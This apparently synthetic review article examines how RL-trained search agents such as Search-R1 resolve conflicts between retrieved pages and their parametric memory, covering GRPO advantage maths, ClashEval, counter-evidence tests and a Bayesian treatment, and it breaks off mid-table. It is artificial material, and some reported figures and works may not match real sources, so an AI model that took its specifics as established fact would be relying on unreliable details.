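# Conflicts between retrieved documents and a search agent's own memory under reinforcement learning

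## How search agents are trained and what counts as a conflict

A search agent is a language model that alternates between reasoning, issuing search queries and reading the results before it answers a question. Developers commonly train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions and the attempts that score well become more likely. The agent can get an answer from its parametric memory, meaning whatever it can state from its trained weights without consulting a document, or from the pages its searches return. When the two disagree, the agent has to choose between them. It is an open question whether training leaves it too ready to accept pages, too reliant on its memory, or able to judge each case.

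Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, which describes a method for training search agents, print a clear example. The question asks where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. A version of the model that learned without a search engine took the singer to be Beyoncé and answered Houston. The version that learned with one looked up the fragrance, found a Wikipedia passage crediting it to Britney Spears, looked up her birthplace and answered McComb, Mississippi, which is correct. (Strictly, the Houston answer comes from a sibling with the same starting weights, so it is only a stand-in for what the search agent itself remembered.)

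Here the page was right and memory was wrong, but the reverse can also be true. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asks models who directed *Supercock*, an obscure film. The right answer is Gus Trikonis, but the experiment inserts a sentence naming David Nutter before the question. A model that always follows the text it is given answers correctly about the fragrance but not about the film. Both cases are knowledge conflicts in the narrow sense that a document supports a different answer from the one in parametric memory.

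### The agent loop and Search-R1's training recipe

The older way of giving documents to a language model is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system typically searches once and gives the results to the model, which then writes an answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with search agents, where the model decides when to search, how to phrase the query and what to do with the results, over several rounds. A search agent therefore partly picks its own evidence, which affects whether it encounters a conflict. If the agent in the fragrance example had searched for Beyoncé's birthplace, it would presumably have found an accurate page about Houston and encountered no conflict.

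Search-R1 prompts the model to reason between one pair of markers whenever it gets new information, to write a query between a second pair if it lacks some knowledge, and to put its final answer between a third. The model generates text until it closes a query or an answer. After a query, the software runs the search, appends the top three passages and lets the model continue from there. After an answer, the attempt ends. If the model produces neither, the software inserts an instruction to rethink. Each attempt is limited to four actions. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the first token to the final answer. Jin and colleagues kept the prompt bare to avoid steering the model towards any particular strategy. It contains no instruction for handling a passage that contradicts the model's memory.

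The training questions come from two public datasets: Natural Questions, a general question-answering set, and HotpotQA, whose questions require the model to combine several facts. The agents search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia using the E5 retriever. They are Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 or 14 billion parameters, and training runs for 500 steps.

The reward is an exact match. A rollout scores 1 if its final answer is the same string as the dataset's answer, and 0 otherwise. There is no credit for sound reasoning or for agreeing with a page, although a small penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point. This is an outcome reward, and two things follow from it:

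- The score does not depend on where the answer came from. A rollout that recalls McComb from memory and one that copies it from Wikipedia earn the same 1.
- "Correct" means "matches the answer key". An agent that found the right page and wrote only "McComb" would score the same 0 as one that wrote "Houston". The corpus is also old: Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, so where a fact has changed since 2018 the model's memory can be fresher than the page, and the reward favours whichever answer the key happens to have.

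A rollout mixes text written by the model with passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Training raises the probability of the tokens in a successful rollout, so including the retrieved passages would train the model to write encyclopedia text. Jin and colleagues therefore compute the loss only over the tokens that the model generated. Masking out the retrieved tokens raised the average score over seven test sets from 0.343 to 0.431 for the 7-billion-parameter base model, and from 0.262 to 0.303 for the 3-billion-parameter one.

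The masked passages still sit in the context and influence everything the model writes after them. So the reward mostly adjusts how the model uses a passage, and does not directly write the passage's contents into its memory. (Some facts can still seep in, since the model often restates in its own reasoning what it has just read, and those tokens do count.)

Jin and colleagues also varied the number of passages per search. Three passages gave the best average score, 0.431, compared with 0.375 for one and 0.400 for five. They suggest that five passages brought in more irrelevant text, which may teach a model to rely less on what it retrieves. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the quality of the documents during training affects how much an agent relies on documents afterwards.

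### GRPO, and questions that give no signal

To turn scores into an update, the training algorithm calculates each rollout's advantage, which is how much better it scored than expected. Search-R1's default algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict the expected score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that needs less memory and does not use the second model. GRPO runs several rollouts on the same question and uses their average score as the expected score.

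Jin and colleagues also tried GRPO, with five rollouts per question. Models learned faster with GRPO than with PPO, and three of the four 3- and 7-billion-parameter models they compared did better on average, but the reward sometimes collapsed late in training. *ReSearch* (2025), a similar project from the same month, used GRPO throughout, and *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and agentic search, also uses it.

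For a group of G rollouts with rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. Some versions leave out the division by σ. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes one of these, under the name Dr. GRPO, on the grounds that the division biases the optimization. Every token that the model wrote in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage, so the queries, the reasoning and the answer all share the credit or the blame.

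With four rollouts and right-or-wrong rewards there are only five possible outcomes:

| Correct rollouts | Group mean | Advantage without division (correct / wrong) | Advantage with division (correct / wrong) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 4 | 0 | none / 0 | none / 0 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +1.00 / −1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | +0.25 / −0.75 | +0.58 / −1.73 |
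| 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 / none | 0 / none |

In the top and bottom rows, every rollout's reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. Dividing by the standard deviation would give 0/0, but in practice a small constant in the denominator makes the result 0, as in the version that *F-GRPO* (2026) writes out. The model learns nothing about the question from such a group, even though all the rollouts had to be generated. Only the penalty for drifting from the starting model still affects the update.

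Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that if k of the G rollouts are correct, the GRPO update points from the average wrong rollout towards the average right one. Its size scales with √(k(G−k))/G, the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards, which is largest for an even split and zero for a unanimous group. If the model gets a question right with probability p, the chance of a unanimous group is pᴳ + (1−p)ᴳ. For four rollouts, this is 12.5% when p is 0.5 and about 66% when p is 0.9. On Big-Math, a set of some 215,000 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight. That figure may not hold for search questions, which have their own spread of difficulty, but the formula applies to any right-or-wrong reward.

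*Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) points out that the problem also grows during training, because the model comes to answer easy questions correctly every time while it keeps failing the hard ones. *DAPO* (2025) and ZGCM-1 both discard unanimous groups and sample more questions until the batch is full, but the discarded questions still provide no training signal.

When an agent's memory and the retrieved page agree on the right answer, a competent agent scores 1 on all four rollouts, whichever source it used, and learns nothing because the scores are equal. When the page is wrong and memory is right, an agent with a firm habit of following pages copies the wrong answer and scores 0 on all four. It again learns nothing, even though the habit caused the error. Training can move it towards relying on its memory only if it happens to reject the page's answer in at least one of the four rollouts,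 and the rarer such questions are in training, the fewer chances it has to do so. Similarly, an agent that habitually relies on a wrong memory must accept the page's answer in at least one rollout before the reward can favour accepting it.

### Which disagreements count

The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) divides conflicts by where the two answers come from. In a context-memory conflict, something in the model's context contradicts its memory, as with both the fragrance and the film. In an inter-context conflict, two documents contradict each other, as when one page gives McComb and another gives a different town. In an intra-memory conflict, the contradiction is within the model's weights, and the model answers the same question differently when the wording changes. The benchmark paper *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (October 2026) still starts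 from this scheme.

A search agent can meet all of these conflicts in a single rollout, and they are not independent. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier work in which models facing two contradictory passages preferred the one that agreed with their memory, so a conflict between documents is often partly a conflict with memory. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which studies intra-memory conflicts, notes that an experimenter can partly control a context-memory conflict by changing the context, but cannot control a conflict inside the weights this way.

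Whether a page conflicts with memory depends on the model. Xu and colleagues warn that a dataset of contradictory documents contains conflicts only for models that hold the contradicted beliefs, so experimenters have to select items to suit the model they are testing. They usually find out what a model believes by asking for its closed-book answer, which it gives without documents or tools. Jeripity Venkata asks the question alone and takes one answer at the least random setting.

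A closed-book answer is a reasonable but imperfect measure of what a model remembers. If the model's memory is inconsistent, rewording the question could change the answer. Training can also change what the model recalls, so a closed-book answer from before training may not reflect what the trained agent remembers.

### The four combinations and the two error rates

Xu and colleagues name two main causes of conflict between page and memory. Facts change after the model's training data ends, which usually leaves memory wrong and the page right. Or someone has put false information on the page, which leaves the page wrong even where memory is right. These call for opposite responses, so it helps to lay out all the combinations:

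| | Page right | Page wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Memory right** | No conflict; either source gives the right answer | Conflict; the agent should keep its remembered answer |
| **Memory wrong** | Conflict; the agent should adopt the page's answer | Neither source helps; the agent needs another search |

The bottom-right cell covers two cases. The page and the agent's memory may contain the same error, in which case nothing alerts the agent, or different errors, in which case they conflict but neither is correct.

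Each of the other two conflict cells has its own error. In the top-right cell, where memory is right and the page is wrong, the error is over-deference, which means the agent adopts the page's answer. In the bottom-left cell, where memory is wrong and the page is right, the error is stubborn override, which means the agent keeps its remembered answer. The rate of each error is the share of cases in its cell where the error occurs.

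Other papers count slightly different things under similar names. *ClashEval* (2024), a test of six models, calls the two errors "context bias" and "prior bias" and puts answers that match neither source in a separate category. *HealthContradict* (2025), on medical questions, counts any wrong answer, so a model that reads a misleading document and gives a third answer of its own still counts as misled. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) classifies only wrong answers, by comparing the model's answers with and without the document. If the wrong answer is the same both times, the paper assumes the model ignored the document.

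The narrower counts are safer, because many wrong answers have nothing to do with a conflict. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) set aside the cases where a model kept its mistaken memory and sorted the remaining wrong answers. In 42 of these, only the format was wrong, and in 13 the model was right and the dataset's label was wrong.

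Accuracy alone cannot distinguish over-deference from stubborn override. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. The agent's memory and the retrieved page are both right on 600, only memory is right on 50, only the page is right on 250, and neither is right on 100. An agent that always adopts the page's answer gets 600 + 250 = 850 right, with an over-deference rate of 100% and a stubborn-override rate of 0%. A second agent never gives up a right memory for a wrong page, but keeps a fifth of its wrong memories when the page is right. It also gets 600 + 50 + 200 = 850 right, with an over-deference rate of 0% and a stubborn-override rate of 20%. If each of the two kinds of conflict had 150 questions instead, then with the same behavior the first agent would get 750 right and the second 870.

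ClashEval tested models that are now long out of date, including Claude Opus and GPT-4o. When only the document was right, Claude Opus chose it 90.1% of the time and GPT-4o 90.3%, so a test made up only of such questions would have rated them about equal. When only the model's memory was right, Claude Opus kept its answer 58.5% of the time and GPT-4o 32.7%.

The remaining possibility is that an agent weighs each case, choosing between memory and page according to how reliable each is on the question at hand. Adding its over-deference and stubborn-override rates tests for this, provided that answers matching neither source are excluded. If an agent follows the page with a fixed probability q, regardless of which source is right, its over-deference rate is q and its stubborn-override rate is 1 − q. The two add up to 1 whether it always believes the page, always believes memory or tosses a coin.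 The sum can fall below 1 only if the agent's choice tracks which source is right. On ClashEval's numbers, with answers matching neither source removed, the sum is about 0.39 for Claude Opus and 0.69 for GPT-4o.

Both models were therefore weighing the pages against their memories to some extent, Claude Opus more so. The sum does not show which cue they used. A model could notice that a page looks implausible, or it could keep the memories it is most sure of. An agent that relies on spotting implausible pages would be vulnerable to well-written false ones.

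## Tests that give a language model one contradicting document

A search agent starts as an ordinary language model, which may already tend to accept or ignore documents before reinforcement learning begins. The simplest way to measure this tendency is to pick a question the model can answer from memory, show it a document with a different answer, and ask again. The two studies that set the pattern for this test seem to disagree. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, found that models often ignored the document, while Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that models mostly accepted it.

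### Swapped names and fluent counter-evidence

Longpre and colleagues took questions whose answer is a named entity and replaced that entity everywhere in the passage that contained it. One question asks whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the altered passage has the country declaring war on Taiwan instead of Germany. Their main model was a T5 reader, a text-generating model that they had fine-tuned to answer questions from a single retrieved passage. They kept only the questions that it got right from the original passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

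M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer, and pₛ is the share on which it gives the substitute. Answers that match neither are not counted.

The reader trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute answer on more than half of the questions. It gave the original answer on up to 20% of questions, and a reader trained on news questions did so on up to 75%. Many of the other answers matched neither entity. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of these and found that almost half were made up and did not appear in the passage.

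Much of the memory in this experiment came from the fine-tuning itself. The memorization ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set and 27.1% on new questions whose answers had come up in training. On new questions whose answers had not come up, it was 1.5%. So the reader was mostly clinging to answers it had recently learned to give, which is weaker evidence about facts from pre-training. (The ratio did rise with model size, though, and for the largest models it rose even on the unfamiliar answers.)

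Readers also relied more on memory in the test when they had been fine-tuned on worse search results, which contained the answer less often. Readers fine-tuned on passages that always contained the answer hardly relied on memory at all. This was supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, but it suggests that a model can learn how far to trust documents from how useful they were in training.

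Xie and colleagues suspected that the swapped passages were just bad text. If "London" replaces "Washington D.C." in a sentence about the American capital and its Washington Monument, the rest of the sentence still points to Washington. So they had a language model write the counter-evidence from scratch:

1. They asked the model under test for its closed-book answer and a paragraph of supporting background.
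2. They picked a different answer and had ChatGPT write a paragraph in support of it.
3. A separate model checked that each paragraph really supported its answer.
4. They dropped any question on which the model changed its answer after reading its own supporting paragraph, since its belief was evidently not firm.

Most of the questions came from PopQA, which has about 14,000 on people, places and works. The models chose between the remembered answer, the counter-answer and "uncertain".

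The same models that kept their remembered answers when given the swapped passages adopted the answers in the freshly written ones. The difference between T5 and later models therefore does not fully explain the disagreement with Longpre and colleagues. With two written paragraphs against its memory and none in favor, ChatGPT kept its remembered answer 3.7% of the time and GPT-4 8.9%. Xie and colleagues also read 50 cases in which a model had kept its answer despite a single written paragraph contradicting it. In 34, the cause was an ambiguous paragraph, a leading question or common sense that no paragraph could plausibly overturn.

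I would be cautious about putting all of this down to coherence, because the written paragraphs were also more persuasive.

 

One of the counter-evidence paragraphs, which says Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites the French government's official website. The instructions also told the models to answer from the evidence. Accepting the counter-evidence was often correct, because it supported the true answer whenever a model's memory was wrong. On PopQA, ChatGPT's closed-book answers were wrong 44.4% of the time and right 44.6% of the time. The acceptance rate therefore includes both cases where a model wrongly gave up a correct answer and cases where it corrected a mistake.

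Models kept their memories much more often when some of the evidence agreed with them. The table gives the memorization ratio on PopQA, in percent, for different mixtures of passages:

| Passages for memory / against it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama2-70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 / 2 | 3.7 | 8.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 / 2 | 30.0 | 50.3 | 21.6 |
| 1 / 1 | 43.0 | 65.4 | 58.4 |
| 2 / 2 | 63.3 | 75.4 | 62.9 |
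| 2 / 1 | 86.2 | 91.0 | 72.9 |

Xie and colleagues call this a strong confirmation bias. The label seems fair for GPT-4, which kept its answer half the time even when passages contradicting it outnumbered those supporting it two to one. It is less clear for ChatGPT, which scored 43% in the 1 / 1 row, because a reader with no memory, choosing at random between two equally good passages, would score 50%.

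A different test gives better evidence that ChatGPT's memory influenced its answers. When Xie and colleagues cut the paragraph contradicting memory down to a bare answer with no supporting argument, ChatGPT's acceptance of that answer fell from 56.7% to 18.8%. When they cut the paragraph supporting memory in the same way, ChatGPT chose the remembered answer about as often as before (43.9%, compared with 42.7%).

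The order of the passages also had a large effect on some models. Given one passage supporting its remembered answer and one contradicting it, Llama2-7B kept that answer 33.3% of the time if the supporting passage came first and 82.8% if it came last. Order barely affected GPT-4's answers. A search engine's ranking could therefore determine which answer some models give, regardless of which page is right.

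### Plausibility, confidence and sources

*ClashEval* measured how wrong a document's answer can be before a model rejects it. Its 1,294 questions cover drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. For each question, the experimenters changed the answer in a real document by varying amounts. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and gave names slight, significant or comical changes, such as "Miameme" for Miami in the comical version.

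One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It changed its answer to match a document that gave 30 or 45 mg, but kept 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. Across the dataset, models adopted the document's answer less often the further it was from the reference answer. Claude Opus followed wrong documents 30% less than GPT-4o did when the documents were altered to the same degree.

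Longpre and colleagues had seen something similar in their much smaller reader. When they replaced a number or date with text, such as a person's name, the reader kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data.

This cue misses the errors a real page is likely to contain, such as a slightly wrong dose or a figure from the previous edition. It may also lead the model to favor its outdated memory over a correct document when the facts have changed a lot since training, because the cue partly measures agreement with that memory.

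The model's confidence in its own answer is another cue. *ClashEval* measured it as the probability the model gave to the words of its closed-book answer. In all six subject areas, the model adopted the document's answer more often when that probability was lower. A model that weighs each conflict case by case should behave this way, provided its confidence tracks accuracy. *ClashEval* also improved results on its own benchmark by taking these probabilities into account.

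Most of these tests also leave out a page's author or publisher. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models pairs of conflicting claims and varied the stated source. Every model preferred a claim with a source to one without. When the two claims had different types of sources, all of the models broadly ranked governments first, newspapers second, and social media users and other individuals last. The choice also depended partly on which claim came first. Since this effect was weaker where source preferences were stronger, the researchers consider their estimates conservative.

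That ranking is sensible on average, but it depends on the source's stated name, so a false page that carries a government's name would presumably benefit as much as a real government page. The experiment also compares claims with each other rather than with the model's memory, so it does not show how respectable a source must be to overturn a firm belief.

### What the instructions ask for

In most of these tests, the experimenters expect the model to answer from the document, so they count it as a failure if the model answers from memory, even when the memory is correct. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) asked how the result changes when the task calls for something other than answering from the document.

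They first established what each model believed, counting a belief only if the model gave the same answer under several wordings of the question and rejected the alternative. They then prepared three kinds of passage: one that agreed with the belief, one that contradicted it plausibly and one that contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model believes that a boulder from an asteroid made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction attributes them to Mars's gravity and the absurd one to a dance party.

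The passages went into several tasks:

- **Extraction.** The model copies the sentence that answers the question, which needs almost no knowledge. Conflict made little difference here.
- **Context only.** The model must answer from the passage and ignore its beliefs. Every model did worse when the passage contradicted its belief. GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the test, had the largest gap, about 31 points between agreeing and absurd passages.
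- **Memory only.** The model must answer from its own knowledge and treat the passage as a distraction. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one.
- **Both.** The model must report its own view and the passage's view.

GPT-5.2 therefore made errors both by drawing on its beliefs when it was supposed to use the passage and by drawing on the passage when it was supposed to use its beliefs. Stronger wording in the instructions changed overall accuracy but not how the passage types ranked by accuracy.

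The setting closest to a search agent's gave the model two passages, one for each answer, without telling it which source to prefer. A good response had to acknowledge both answers. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine how many of the right options a model picked with how few wrong ones it added:

| Model | Plausible contradiction | Absurd contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo2-7B | 43.3 | 46.3 |
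| OLMo2-13B | 60.9 | 65.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.2 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.7 | 66.6 |

All six models were worse at reporting a disagreement between two believable passages. GPT-5.2 did no better than Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model from the family that Search-R1 trains.

Sun and colleagues also repeated the contradicting passage several times. This raised accuracy on the context-only task about as much as adding a careful explanation did, or more. The remaining errors tended to favor whichever answer appeared most often. Search results often include several pages that copy from one another, so a model with this weakness could mistake repetition for independent support.

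Their last experiment compares GPT-4o's grades for free-text answers with those of human annotators. Many studies use a language model as the grader, but the model's own knowledge can influence its grades. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, while the annotators agreed with one another at 0.90. GPT-4o marked one answer wrong because the home toothache remedies in it were dangerous, although the answer followed the passage and reached the expected conclusion.

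### Three regimes

Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies disagree because they tested different situations. He distinguishes three of them and predicts what will matter most in each:

- If the model sees only a document, the quality of the document decides.
- If the model's own answer is also in play, what decides is how well the model knows the fact.
- If the instructions name the source to use, the instructions decide.

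To test this, he split 450 PopQA questions into three equal groups by the number of visits to the subject's Wikipedia page. The contradicting document was a single sentence that confidently gave a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one. In one condition, the sentence came before the question. In another, the model answered first and was then told in a second message that a new source disagreed. In a further experiment with 100 of the questions, he told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned it that the document might contain errors.

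The table shows how often each model adopted the sentence's answer, in percent:

| Model | Sentence alone, famous subjects | After answering, obscure subjects | After answering, famous subjects | Told to use own knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
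| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

When given only the sentence, four of the five models adopted its answer almost every time, even for famous subjects. Once they had committed to an answer, all of them except Gemini held on to famous facts noticeably more often than obscure ones. In a regression, the odds of following the sentence fell by 31 to 40% for each one-unit increase in log page views. When told to answer only from the document, every model followed it essentially always.

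Telling the models to use their own knowledge had the largest effect. When given the same kind of false sentence with this instruction, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer only 6.1% of the time. So the knowledge was still available, and the near-total acceptance in the first column reflects a default reading of the task. If someone states that David Nutter directed *Supercock* and then asks who directed it, the model may reasonably take the statement as a premise. This test doesn't show whether the model would treat a page from its own search the same way.

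Where the model's own answer appears in the conversation also matters. When Jeripity Venkata put the earlier answer in the same message as the sentence ("You said ..."), GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 98.2% of the time overall, compared with 84.0% when the model had given the answer in an earlier turn. A search agent often writes down a tentative answer in its reasoning before it searches, so it might behave more like a model that gave its answer in an earlier turn, but none of these studies tested that.

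Jeripity Venkata also split the single-message results by whether the model's closed-book answer had been correct, which gives a rough check of whether models weigh the false sentence against their memory case by case. Being correct made little difference for GPT-5.5 and Claude. GPT-5.5 adopted the false sentence on 98.2% of the questions it had answered correctly and 98.3% of those it had got wrong, and Claude did so on 93.2% and 95.4%. Llama adopted it much less often on questions it had answered correctly (56.6%) than on the others (83.0%).

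This single-author preprint has some weaknesses. Its questions are mostly about films, books and other creative works. The experiment did not vary document quality, so the prediction for a document on its own rests on comparing the results of Longpre and colleagues with those of Xie and colleagues. The discussion also mistakenly gives GPT-5.5's rate for famous subjects after answering as 94.6%, which is the rate for obscure ones.

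These results also seem to conflict with those of Sun and colleagues. GPT-5.2 did badly when told to use its own knowledge, whereas GPT-5.5 did well. The newer model may be better, but the tests also differ. Sun and colleagues used whole passages and took their questions from datasets in which more than one answer is acceptable, so there was a real case against the model's own answer. Jeripity Venkata used one unsupported sentence, with a warning that the sentence might be wrong. The low rates in the last column of the table are therefore probably close to a best case.

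### Facts that change

Most of the documents so far are artificial, and an edited page about a film director may not be representative of a page that reports a real change. Sun and colleagues describe earlier work with real documents, *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, which found that models updated their answers more reliably than synthetic tests suggest. The models were still biased towards memory, and were more likely to keep a mistaken answer if it appeared anywhere in the document. This could be common, because real pages about a change often mention the old fact along with the new one.

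A model's resistance to a contradicting document might also depend on how changeable the fact is. Jeripity Venkata cites work on a dataset of changing and disputed facts in which changeability predicted resistance better than popularity did. He found no such effect in his own sample, where the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry had no predictive value once he accounted for page views. The two measures were uncorrelated (r = −0.002). But his facts were stable ones, such as who directed a film, and he counted edits to the whole entry, not to the particular fact. Edit counts in that setting mostly reflect how active editors are, so the result is weak evidence about facts that change, such as who is prime minister or a census figure.

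### Models that reason before answering

Search agents reason at length before they answer, but many of the models above answered directly. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent models, most of them built to reason. They took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions for each. They made ten versions of each document with invented names, numbers and dates, using rules to keep each version consistent. For example, the numbers of dead and injured still added up to the total casualties.

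On questions that needed reasoning and whose answers depended on the replaced details, all nine models did significantly worse with the invented versions. GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0 points. The OLMo-3-7B model trained to think before answering lost 8.1 points, and the ordinary instruction-following version lost 7.8. For this pair, then, reasoning before answering did not remove the effect. The largest loss on any type of question was 15.7 points.

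Tighidet and colleagues checked the wrong answers and found that the models had rarely answered with the real facts about the Apollo program. The models seem to have handled familiar material better, and made more mistakes of other kinds when the names were unfamiliar.

The narrower error counts are also preferable because a model that answers wrongly after reading an edited document may have understood it less well, without preferring its own memory.

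### Evidence inside the network

Researchers have also looked for the parts of a network that settle these conflicts. Sun and colleagues describe earlier work that found some attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, specialize in either memory or context. Pruning or adjusting these heads changes which source prevails. Jeripity Venkata adds that this specialization reflects each head's main function and is not exclusive. The title of *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) suggests a simpler mechanism, a single control for how much a model relies on context. The behavioral results partly fit that idea, since changing the instruction moved GPT-5.5 from nearly always following the document to hardly ever doing so. But even when told to use their own knowledge, all five of Jeripity Venkata's models followed the false sentence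 more often for obscure subjects than for famous ones. A single control, if one exists, would have to work alongside some signal of how well the model knows the fact.

### When the model chooses its own query

In all of these tests the experimenter chooses the document, but a search agent must first decide whether to look for one. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) shows how much that decision matters. The researchers collected deaths and departures from office that happened after each model's training data ends. For example, Tony Hoare, the British computer scientist, died in March 2026. In one version of the test, the researchers ask directly whether he is alive, and in the other they ask which veteran British computer scientists could write a foreword for a book on programming language design.

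The test included only indirect requests for which the model recommended the person every time with search switched off, so its memory was consistently out of date. The correcting page was easy to find. The agents identified at least 96.5% of the deaths in nearly every configuration when they were asked directly and given a high reasoning budget. Accuracy on the indirect requests, with each model using its own search tool, was lower by a median of 27.5 points at high effort and 40.5 at low effort.

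Phukan and colleagues gave all the models a common search tool and found from the search records that most of these failures occurred because the agent never checked. In 13 of 15 configurations, this explained more than 75% of the failures involving deaths. At low effort, GPT-5.4 ran no search on 58.5% of the requests about people who had died.

The agent kept a wrong memory without reading the right page, although that page was available. This resembles stubborn override if one looks only at the final answer, but the agent had read nothing that it could override. The same agent might accept almost any document it was given. An agent can therefore have a high acceptance rate in a single-document test and still often give outdated answers from memory.

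When an agent does search, its memory can also shape the query, as in the fragrance example, and the agent may then find mixed evidence, whereas an experimenter would supply only a contradiction. In Xie and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 kept 8.9% of its answers when it saw only contradicting evidence and 65.4% when the evidence was evenly split, which suggests that this difference could matter a lot.

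An agent that doubts a page can run another search, look for the original source or compare several pages. A model given one edited passage has to choose between the passage and its memory without checking either. Its answer shows which one it favors, but not whether it would have checked if it could. This is one reason to alter the results inside an agent's search loop instead.

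## What a reward for correct answers teaches when conflicts are rare

Reinforcement learning changes a model's existing tendency to accept or ignore documents according to which answers earn reward. Predicting this change requires knowing what an ideal agent would do with a page that contradicts its memory, and how much more reward that agent would earn than one that always trusts the page or always trusts its memory.

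### The ideal response to a contradicting page

Suppose an agent remembers the answer A and then reads a page that gives B. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the odds of B against A after reading the page:

P(B | page) / P(A | page) = P(B) / P(A) × P(page gives B | B is true) / P(page gives B | A is true)

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, which come from the agent's memory. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a page like this would give B if B were true than if A were true.

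In an example with invented numbers, memory gives A a probability of 0.90 and B 0.05, so the prior odds are 18 to 1 in favor of A. (The comparison leaves out the remaining 0.05, which belongs to other answers.) If such pages give B with probability 0.9 when B is true and 0.02 when A is true, the likelihood ratio is 45. The odds become 2.5 to 1 in favor of B, which gives B a probability of about 71%. If the pages instead give B with probability 0.2 when A is true, the likelihood ratio is 4.5, and A remains more likely, at 80%. The agent has the same memory and reads the same words in both cases, but it should answer differently because the source is less reliable in the second.

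The accuracy of the agent's confidence matters just as much. If the agent gives an answer 90% confidence, but such answers are right only 60% of the time and the rival is right 20% of the time, the true prior odds are 3 to 1. Even the less reliable page then makes B the better answer, at 60%. To weigh a conflict well, the agent therefore needs calibrated confidence, so that answers it holds with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. It also needs a sense of how reliable the source is. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) points out that Bayes' rule can't determine how much weight a bare statement deserves without a model of its source.

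The likelihood ratio depends on how often pages make this particular error, not just on their overall error rate. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) derives the ratio for a four-choice question. If a source is right with probability a and otherwise picks evenly among the three wrong options, the ratio is 3a/(1 − a), which is 4.5 for a source that is right 60% of the time. With 101 possible answers, the same accuracy would give 150. A mediocre page can therefore be strong evidence if its mistakes are scattered, though it is weak evidence if it may be repeating a common myth.

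Guo and colleagues also tested whether Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B respond to reliability in this way, by telling them that a predictor with a stated accuracy had suggested an answer. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should increase the log-odds of that answer (the natural logarithm of its odds) by 5.89. They rose by only 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma, and both models moved towards the suggestion even when told that the predictor was never right. These are very small models reading one-line hints, so larger agents may do better. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), an older test of several models, found that only GPT-4o, when asked to state its confidence in words, responded to conflicting evidence roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

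The size of a disagreement between a document and a model's memory can reveal a conflict, but not which of them is right. AdaCAD, a method for generating text, pushes a model towards a document more strongly the more the document changes the model's predictions. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) measured the strength of that push on questions with a wrong document. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average was nearly the same whether the model's closed-book answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367).

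### How much reward weighing adds

Let c be the conflict rate, the share of training questions on which memory and document disagree, and let r be the share of those conflicts in which the document is right. Assume that exactly one side is right in every conflict, and that all strategies do equally well on the other questions.

| Strategy | Conflicts answered correctly | Accuracy lost compared with perfect weighing |
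| --- | --- | --- |
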